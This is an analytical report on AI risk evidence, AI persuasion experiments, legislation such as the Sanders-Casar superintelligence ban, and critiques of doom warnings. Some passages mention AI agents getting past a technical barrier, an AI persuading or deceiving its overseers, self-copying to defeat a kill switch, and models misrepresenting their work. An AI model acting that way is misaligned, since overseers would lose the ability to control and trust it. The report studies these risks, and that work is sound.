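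Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that repairs made after the PHP alert caused the National Security Agency's outage because some systems did not restart as expected. The evidence about the banks is second-hand. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI That Caused* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a Washington Sun report that Wall Street and agency sources had given Congress the same explanation. JPMorgan Chase publicly mentioned only a software bug.

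The link is weaker for email and air travel. Microsoft said its outage was not caused by AI or AI agents. It had begun installing the faulty fix months before the PHP alert and has not said what the fix was for. The aviation authority has published nothing that connects its malfunction with AI.

Some specialists doubt that so many failures could be unrelated. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company in Utah, called a coincidence "statistically improbable" and suggested that the systems shared a supplier, an update or a dependency such as AI. But large companies often have outages, and after the first few, reporters and the public look for more. Nobody can say how unlikely this cluster was without knowing how often such failures normally happen. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford University, told the Los Angeles Times (*‘It’s not fine’*, 2026) that a common cause seemed very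 unlikely but he could not rule it out.

Politicians and columnists were less careful. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the* that Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI", meaning superintelligence. Mullin also told reporters that he was 98 per cent certain the failures were not a cyber attack, and blamed new technology running on very old computers, an explanation that does not require superintelligence. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Trust, but prepare*, called the outages the first true wave of unintended consequences from increasingly powerful AI. Their description fits the October disruptions and probably the National Security Agency's outage, but they also apply it to failures that nobody has shown to be connected with AI.

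### Persuasion in conversation

Mass disinformation includes at least three activities: using chatbots to argue with people individually, using AI to fabricate recordings or videos, and running thousands of fake accounts that appear to belong to ordinary citizens. Researchers have better measurements of the chatbot arguments than of the other two.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, a model trying to persuade participants shifted their ratings by 9.4 points, compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive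 combination of model, training and instructions would shift ratings by 15.9 points.

In 2023 many people feared that AI would tailor propaganda to each voter. Tailoring made little difference in these experiments, adding less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. Making many factual claims was more effective, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When researchers told one version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

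Conversation was also 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model. But *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) showed in three experiments with 4,829 people that written messages work too. An operator can therefore influence some people who would never agree to chat with a machine.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could persuade people better than experts in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had time to prepare and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9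 points.

Speed seems to explain much of the difference. AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could rarely tell that a partner was making things up.

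The fourth experiment measured behaviour as well as opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 people rated the policies a second time. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In a follow-up about four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give.

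*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found AI more persuasive than political advertising. Its two experiments, with 19,145 people, tested seven models on the minimum wage and on college fees for illegal immigrants. On the fees question, chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points and a campaign video by 14. The comparison favours the chatbots, because the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the model.

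Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on more than 5,800 people during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in Science, reports that the effects on opinions of candidates were less consistent than the effects on opinions of policies, and several points smaller. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so a hidden campaign might be more or less effective. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people are harder to persuade when they think the model is politically biased.

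### From one conversation to an election

An effect on one person becomes an effect on an election only if enough voters have the conversation. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

average shift among all voters = share of voters reached × effect per conversation

Suppose that 10 million people vote, that one side uses AI to persuade some of them, and that each point on the opinion scale wins one extra vote for every 100 people reached. The last assumption is generous, because opinions of candidates move less than opinions of policies. The table uses the 12.9 points measured right after the conversation and the 1.9 points measured months later.

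| Share of voters reached | Extra votes if they vote immediately | Extra votes if they vote months later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 12,900 | 1,900 |
| 10 per cent | 129,000 | 19,000 |
| 50 per cent | 645,000 | 95,000 |

If all the extra votes come from the other side's supporters, the gap between the sides changes by twice the number of extra votes. With 1 per cent reach and months for the effect to fade, the gap would change by 3,800 votes, or 0.038 percentage points. Very few elections are that close. With 50 per cent reach on the eve of the vote, it would change by 12.9 percentage points, enough to overturn many national results. An opponent who used AI equally well could cancel either effect.

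Reach therefore matters more than further gains in persuasiveness. The people in the experiments had agreed to take part in paid surveys, whereas a campaign would struggle to get half the electorate into a long political conversation. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so the companies that run them have an audience. If one of these companies decided which positions its model would argue for, it could influence far more voters than a foreign propagandist with a better model. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise this possibility, but their experiments don't show that any company is doing it.

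### Fabricated media and fake accounts

The best-known studies of fabricated media come from 2024, when dozens of countries held national elections. In a recording faked that January, President Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. The case showed that someone could attempt such a deception cheaply, but Biden still won the primary.

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections and found no intention to deceive in half of them. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that someone could have made content similar to the deceptive cases cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, counted 27 pieces of AI content that spread widely around the British, French and European elections, and found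 no evidence that they had changed a result. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year, although the company has an interest in reporting a low figure.

These counts omit undetected fabrications, and the most convincing ones are the hardest to detect. Image and video generators have also improved since 2024. The studies are good evidence that the predicted flood of fakes did not decide that year's elections, but they are a poor guide to later ones.

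The evidence on coordinated fake accounts is thinner. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that it had disrupted more than 20 deceptive operations since the start of the year, and that AI had not helped any of them make a breakthrough in building a large audience. Covert influence operations have since begun using AI to hold two-way conversations, and AI writes a growing share of social media posts, according to reports cited by Hackenburg and colleagues. So the part of the 2023 prediction about volume is coming true. It is less clear whether this material changes many people's minds, because a network of fake accounts still has to attract attention and get past the platforms' checks on who is real.

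### What this evidence adds to the case about extinction

The evidence is stronger for cyber attacks than for mass disinformation. Government tests, reports of criminal attacks and the Hugging Face break-in all support the concern about cyber attacks, although nobody has measured how much extra harm AI causes. Experiments show that AI-generated disinformation can persuade people, but election studies have not found the large effects that people feared.

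The argument that people could lose control of superintelligent AI depends partly on whether a system could hack or talk its way past its overseers, and both records bear on that question. The Hugging Face agents got past a technical barrier, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with the wrong goals might persuade the people who oversee it. However, shifting a stranger's view of a policy by 13 points is much easier than talking an engineer out of switching off a system she knows is dangerous.

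Neither record shows that AI systems will develop lasting goals that conflict with ours, or that they could keep people from regaining control. In the espionage campaign, people gave the AI its goal. Engineers restored the systems that failed in the November outages, most within hours or days. OpenAI could also stop the Hugging Face agents once it knew what they were doing.

The danger of cyber attacks can also justify action even if the chance of extinction is zero. A hospital that loses its patient records to criminals suffers the same harm whether or not superintelligence is possible. Fixing security flaws promptly, limiting access and improving monitoring would reduce that harm. A ban on superintelligence would do little to prevent the attacks, because existing models can carry them out.

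## What governments did after the warnings

Less than four months after the extinction statement, the president of the European Commission quoted it to the European Parliament. Governments have since held summits, founded testing institutes and passed laws regulating the most capable models. Some of these measures use the experts' wording. Others began earlier or followed a particular incident, so the warnings did not necessarily cause them.

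Several of the laws use a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model. Lawmakers express this threshold in operations, which are single arithmetic steps.

| Date | Act | Danger named | Duty or threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Ursula von der Leyen's speech | Extinction | None; proposes a global expert panel | No legal effect |
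| October 2023 | Joe Biden's executive order | Weapons, cyber attack, evasion of human control | Report training above 10²⁶ operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "Catastrophic" harm, including from cyber attack and loss of control | None | Not binding; the British and US institutes have new names |
| June 2024 | EU AI Act | Weapons, cyber attack, loss of control, disinformation, discrimination | Test models and reduce risks, normally above 10²⁵ operations | Duties for these models apply since August 2025 |
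| September 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Mass casualties, attacks on infrastructure | Safety plan and shutdown ability above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in cost | Vetoed |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Publish safety plans, report incidents | In force |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
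| March 2026 | Data centre moratorium bill | Dangers of AI in general | No new data centres until Congress passes safeguards | Not enacted |
| September 2026 | Carolina Principles | None specifically | Prefer existing rules for each sector | Not binding; G20 leaders due to adopt them in December |
| September 2026 | Sanders-Casar bill | Systems that could disempower humanity | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI | Stalled; due to return in January |
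| September 2026 | White House accord | Superintelligence, in its title | Internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary |
| November 2026 | Andy Burnham's call for a "Manchester Compact" | AI that improves itself beyond human control | None yet; four proposed guardrails | Britain to negotiate in 2027 |

The European threshold is a tenth of California's, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU's rules for the riskiest models but not under SB 53.

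### From a quotation to a summit

In her annual address on 13 September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen cited the warning about extinction from "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" and proposed a global panel on AI like the one that assesses climate science (ANSA, 2023). She also promised to open the EU's supercomputers to AI companies and urged lawmakers to adopt the AI Act quickly. They were already negotiating its final text and had another meeting planned for 2 October, according to Mangin's *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*. The warning supported her case for a panel, but it didn't prompt the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021.

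Rishi Sunak went further in a speech on 26 October 2023. He quoted the same statement and said that in extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but added that people did not need to lose sleep over this risk at the time. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and said Britain would not rush to regulate.

The following week, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the EU at a British summit. It refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" but not to extinction. It lists cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI that amplifies disinformation as particular concerns. The signatories promised to cooperate on research, and the United States announced its own safety institute. Some governments and companies also agreed that state bodies would test models before release, but none of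 these commitments required a company to withhold a model that failed.

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 was more demanding. It required developers to notify the government when they trained a model above the threshold, and to hand over the results of their safety tests. The order covered models that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyber attacks, or evade human control through deception. It also dealt with discrimination, fraud and workers' rights. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He didn't need a vote of Congress because it was an executive order and not a law.

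### Laws for the largest models

The AI Act contains special rules for general models with "systemic risk". Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The act's recitals, which explain its purpose but impose no duties, list dangers including help with making weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models, disinformation, and harmful discrimination. The largest chain of harm they describe could affect an entire city, field of activity or community, which is far short of extinction.

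The phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" in the recitals also appears almost word for word in the Bletchley Declaration. Negotiators reached political agreement on the act five weeks after the summit. The shared wording is good evidence that the summit influenced how the law describes the danger, although the law was already well under way.

California's SB 1047 was more directly connected to the warnings, because it was co-sponsored by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had warned of extinction. The bill would have required developers to have a written safety plan, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. The state could have sued them if their model caused critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyber attack on infrastructure.

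Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a rule based on the size and cost of models could give people a false sense of security, because a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. His objection has some force. Training computation is easy to measure before anyone tests a model, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computation.

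### The turn of 2025

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its testing body the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to work on loss of control, and in November 2026 it gave the prime minister a starker warning about that risk than most governments have published.

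The US institute has changed its name twice. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Trump has adopted the word *superintelligence* without the warning that usually comes with it. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" and that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In the same remarks he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

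### State laws and federal promises

In September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed another California AI bill, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control, if the escape could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

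SB 53 mentions loss of control but mostly requires companies to disclose information. A company may comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois' SB 315 also concerns frontier developers.

The federal government has no comparable law. It relies on voluntary tests before release, though it temporarily halted two Anthropic models in June 2026 on security grounds, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). Although it speaks against regulation, it can evidently still intervene when it sees a specific danger, but it does so without published criteria that companies could follow or critics could contest.

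The federal government became more active on AI in September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. On 23 September Sam Altman and Dario Amodei warned the UN Security Council about the dangers of AI. Two days later, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which the Chinese government calls an AI dialogue. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce the accord, and the Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force.

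These steps came soon after the warnings, but the talks with China were not a response to Coxon. Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reported that by 2 September, six days before Coxon resigned, people already expected Trump and Xi Jinping to discuss AI at their meeting.

### The G20 and the British prime minister

In the first week of September, ministers from the G20, a group of the world's largest economies that includes China and Russia, unanimously endorsed the Carolina Principles, a US proposal. According to Eastland, the principles favour separate rules for each sector, discourage new AI regulators, and encourage governments to consider the losses from delaying useful products. InfoCom reported that Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, supported innovation at the meeting but also warned of new threats, citing recent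 attacks by models that had gone out of control.

The principles leave more room for new rules than their reputation suggests. MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation* quotes the advice to use existing approaches "where appropriate" and to keep new regulation for matters those approaches cannot address. A bank regulator can deal with an AI system that approves loans, but no regulator of banks, medicines or aircraft is responsible for AI that improves itself. A government could therefore endorse the principles and still propose rules on self-improving AI. Creating a new body to enforce those rules would be harder to reconcile with the text.

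Burnham, the British prime minister, made such a proposal on 30 November 2026 while answering questions from a parliamentary committee. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails: people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check their work, and the technology serves the public and is kept from bad actors. Burnham wants the G20 to agree to them as a Manchester Compact while Britain leads the group in 2027. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

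Burnham relied mainly on a letter the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before, which said that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute said it was "highly uncertain" about this, according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). It also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

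Burnham told the committee that the institute was not certain. The quotation in his office's press release, that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", is worded less carefully. His case for independent checks holds even if self-improving AI is years away, as long as the institute is right that nobody can yet show the safety methods will work.

The hearing came three days after hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the hackers had used AI tools, but investigators had not established who was responsible. He ordered an investigation and a review of cyber defences across government. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which has been before Parliament since November 2025. The bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

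The government presented two different dangers together. An attack by people using AI shows that government departments need better defences, but it provides little evidence about whether AI systems will soon improve themselves beyond human control, which is the danger the compact is meant to address.

Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, but announced no law requiring them to accept it. Anthropic had already refused to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to the institute before release, according to TechCentral.ie. Amodei nevertheless endorsed Burnham's proposal and said that human control needs "real mechanisms behind it".

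### The bill to ban superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, was the first prominent US politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He announced the legislation with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, on 3 September 2026 and released the text on 23 September.

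Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw any system that meets either of its two definitions of artificial superintelligence. The first covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

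The first definition is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence. A system that only matched people at many kinds of work would qualify. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on the day of the announcement that the company's new Astra model might count as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI roughly equal to people across many tasks. A regulator who accepted that could conclude that the bill banned a product already on the market. The second definition is closer to what the experts fear, but it would be hard to apply because nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government.

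The bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a model and obtain approval before releasing it. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Read literally, the rule on deception could apply to many existing models, since researchers have already found that some misrepresent their work. The department would need to decide what kind and amount of deception makes a model illegal.

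Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. Individuals could spend up to 20 years in prison. Stoll reports in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* that Sanders' office compares this with the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is only partly apt, because a bomb maker knows what he is building, while an AI developer may discover a model's abilities only after training it. Approval at the planning stage would only partly solve this problem.

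Some people who fear superintelligence object to the bill too. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said people in the technology industry have resisted a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would instruct the new department and the State Department to seek such agreements, but the domestic pause would begin whether or not any were reached. The case for the bill depends heavily on the pause persuading China to negotiate, which is not certain but could do more good than any company's promise. If Chinese developers carried on instead, the United States might lose its lead without making anyone much safer.

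Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have promoted a narrower bill that would require developers to give AI systems a "kill switch" that a person can activate. The switch would help in ordinary failures, such as an agent that starts deleting the wrong files. It would offer less protection against the systems the experts fear most, because a very capable system might copy itself elsewhere or persuade its operators not to use the switch. Moran says that "we need AI to flourish" and wants Congress to proceed carefully.

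The Sanders-Casar bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers and can give it hearings and votes. To become law, it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto.

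### The warnings in the midterm elections

Coxon resigned eight weeks before the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within days of the resignation. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed a bipartisan committee.

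Republican leaders showed little urgency. House Speaker Mike Johnson scheduled a vote on a narrow bill about data centres, and the House had only four more working days before the election. Democrats turned the delay into a campaign argument. Joe Morelle of New York said that AI should be among the top priorities of the next Congress and that Republicans should be ashamed of doing nothing. But the senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of those who make them.

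Local voters also approved 46 of 47 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). Sanders called this "an unmistakable message" to Congress. The votes show clear opposition to data centres, but they do not show how many people were worried about human survival, because people also oppose data centres for their demand for electricity and water.

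Polls measure that worry more directly. In a Politico poll, about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. But a voter can believe that and still choose a candidate because of prices or health care, so the Democrats' victory is weak evidence that fear of AI wins elections. It did give politicians who share the fear more power to act on it.

Sanders set out his own case on the Senate floor on 2 December. He declared AI a national emergency, which had no legal force because only the president can formally declare one. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* (Curi, 2026) describes a political strategy built around human survival and a ban on superintelligence. The speech also covered jobs, privacy, children's well-being, democracy, cyber attacks and the autumn outages, which Sanders said could mark the start of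 catastrophic breakdowns. Investigators have linked only some of those outages to AI, and only indirectly.

Sanders relied on experts, quoting Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Evan Hubinger, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*. He also said that most scientists believe AI could become smarter than people in the very near future. The public letters can't show what most scientists believe, because scientists who disagree with them don't sign.

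Sanders compared AI to a toy that injures children and a restaurant that makes its customers ill, and asked why Congress allows AI without basic safeguards. These comparisons support the inspections and pre-sale approval in his bill, but not a permanent ban, since health inspectors let a restaurant reopen once it is safe. Sanders instead justified the ban by saying that he "would rather be safe than sorry". This is the argument from stakes again, and its strength depends on the evidence that a ban would make people safer.

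Anthropic announced a six-week delay in the next stage of one model's development, according to WSOC-TV. Common Dreams (2026) presented the speech alongside this news, but described the company as "halting development" of its most advanced models.

### Which acts the warnings caused

Governments might have taken some of these steps without the warnings. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 alarmed both experts and politicians, so it could explain both the letters of 2023 and the official response. Other things influenced politicians too. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president became more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

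The link between warnings and government action is strongest where the people who gave the warnings also worked on the measure, as with SB 1047, or where its text borrows their words. Drafts of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in March 2026, quote both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). However, the pause letter was about training new models, while the bill would stop the construction of data centres, including those that run existing models (U.S. Senate, 2026).

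Other government actions were already under way before the extinction statement. Britain had announced £100 million in April for an AI taskforce, the forerunner of its institute. Members of the European Parliament had backed rules for general models in committee on 11 May 2023, nearly three weeks before the statement. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May. He announced the Bletchley summit on 7 June, a week after the statement, and later quoted the statement. The experts and company heads probably influenced the summit's subject, but the statement alone can't account for it.

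Sanders's campaign began before the two events that drew attention to it in 2026. He had introduced his data centre bill four months before the Hugging Face breach, and he announced the ban five days before Coxon resigned. Incidents may still explain part of what happened that year. Common Dreams presents the Sanders-Casar bill as a response to AI agents that had escaped their developers' control, and Sanders himself cited frightening stories about companies losing control. The breach gave him a concrete example, and Coxon's resignation made other members of Congress more willing to listen, though they had passed no law on superintelligence by December.

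Burnham's announcements responded to both a cyberattack and expert warnings. The government would probably have reviewed its cyber defences after losing online services to hackers, whatever experts said about superintelligence. The Manchester Compact was influenced more by the institute's letter and Burnham's conversations with Amodei and Demis Hassabis, because its central concern is AI that improves itself, which was not involved in the attack on the benefits department.

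## The case that the warnings serve AI companies

Andy Burnham's plan for a Manchester Compact draws partly on his conversations with Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run companies that the compact would cover. Many critics of the AI industry distrust such contact. They argue that company heads who call AI a threat to humanity make their products look more valuable, gain influence over the rules and draw attention away from *present harms*, the damage AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud, labour abuse and non-consensual imagery.

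### What the critics said in 2023

The pause letter of March 2023 cited a paper nicknamed "Stochastic Parrots", which likens language models to parrots because they repeat sequences of words according to statistical rules. Within days, four of the paper's authors, including Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, distanced themselves from the letter. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, attributes the harm from AI to "people and corporations deploying automated systems". The four wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

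The extinction statement of May 2023 drew a similar response. The Atlantic's *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, calling the warning a "ghost story" that diverts attention from the problems regulation needs to solve. That August, Bender and the researcher Alex Hanna argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that the real threat is wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care.

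Some of the critics' technical claims have held up poorly. Whittaker saw no "fundamental step changes" in how the systems worked, and Bender and Hanna compared language models to Magic 8 Balls, toys that answer any question at random. Models have since completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which random answers could not plausibly achieve. But the critics' argument about who profits from the warnings does not depend on those claims, because companies could profit in at least four ways even if the danger is real.

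### Promotion

Bender told The Atlantic that warning of existential risk "makes the product seem more powerful." When a company head warns that his systems could end the world, investors conclude that they must be extraordinarily capable. The investors fear missing the returns, so they fund larger systems, which make the next warning easier to believe. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) adds that the warnings help with recruitment, because they make the work sound important and prestigious. Shareholders also gain, including any employees who own shares.

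Critics revived the argument after Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. Richard Seymour wrote in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) that insiders who predict extinction mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) makes much the same argument about stories of AI agents escaping.

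Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) gives an example from GPT-4's system card, a document that describes a model's training and failures. OpenAI included a frightening story about the model but left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped produce its behaviour. Others then repeated the story, which the magazine calls the best advertising money can't buy. The omission made the model look more independent than it was, but that doesn't show why OpenAI left the details out. The magazine also stresses that companies publish system cards voluntarily, a point that applies less to safety plans, which California's SB 53 now requires from the largest developers.

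One objection is that most people don't want to buy something that might kill them. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, imagines a salesman offering a microwave that paralyses its owner and might wipe out humanity. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* adds that the September warnings encouraged calls for pauses just when OpenAI and Anthropic needed rapid growth to justify their valuations and prepare to go public.

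These are good objections for customers and voters, but investors are in a different position. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes venture capitalists who fund ten groups with fantastical plans because one of them might succeed. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of ten companies. If nine fail and the tenth returns $30 million, the fund triples its money. Venture capitalists care mainly about the size of the best outcome, because they can't lose more than they put in. A claim that makes the best outcome look bigger can therefore attract them even if it frightens everyone else.

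### Attention

The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. Legislators, journalists and funders have limited time, and extinction is bigger than any other problem. Legislators hold a hearing on runaway machines instead of one on software that helps employers underpay their staff. AI companies gain because their current products stay on the market under weak rules. The employers, landlords and police forces that use those products gain as well.

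Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, told The Atlantic that the extinction story distracts people from problems they could start working on today. The magazine also suggests that powerful people might prefer to discuss extinction because the collapse of civilisation would hurt the privileged too, whereas present harms fall mainly on marginalised communities.

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes a subtler kind of distraction. Data centres raise political questions about who supplies the land, water and electricity and who receives the profits. If the main concern is whether a future machine will escape, these political questions start to look like engineering problems, and the people who live near a data centre have little to contribute.

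The psychologist Gary Marcus accepts part of this argument without dismissing the people who give the warnings. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) says that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse, but he values Coxon's account of what people at the two companies think.

The distraction hypothesis assumes that attention to one danger takes attention away from another. But fear of extinction might also lead a parliament to hold more AI hearings of every kind. Bristow and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how much, if at all, the two causes compete for resources.

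### Authority

If AI is an unprecedented technical danger, the people who build it seem the natural ones to consult. Officials ask company heads and their researchers what might go wrong, and the answers shape the rules. Tenants, patients and workers who know a great deal about present harms have less influence because they can't explain how a model works.

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, openly claimed authority for AI companies in May 2023. According to The Nation, he told NBC that "there's no one in the government that can get it right" and that he would rather let the existing companies set the boundaries.

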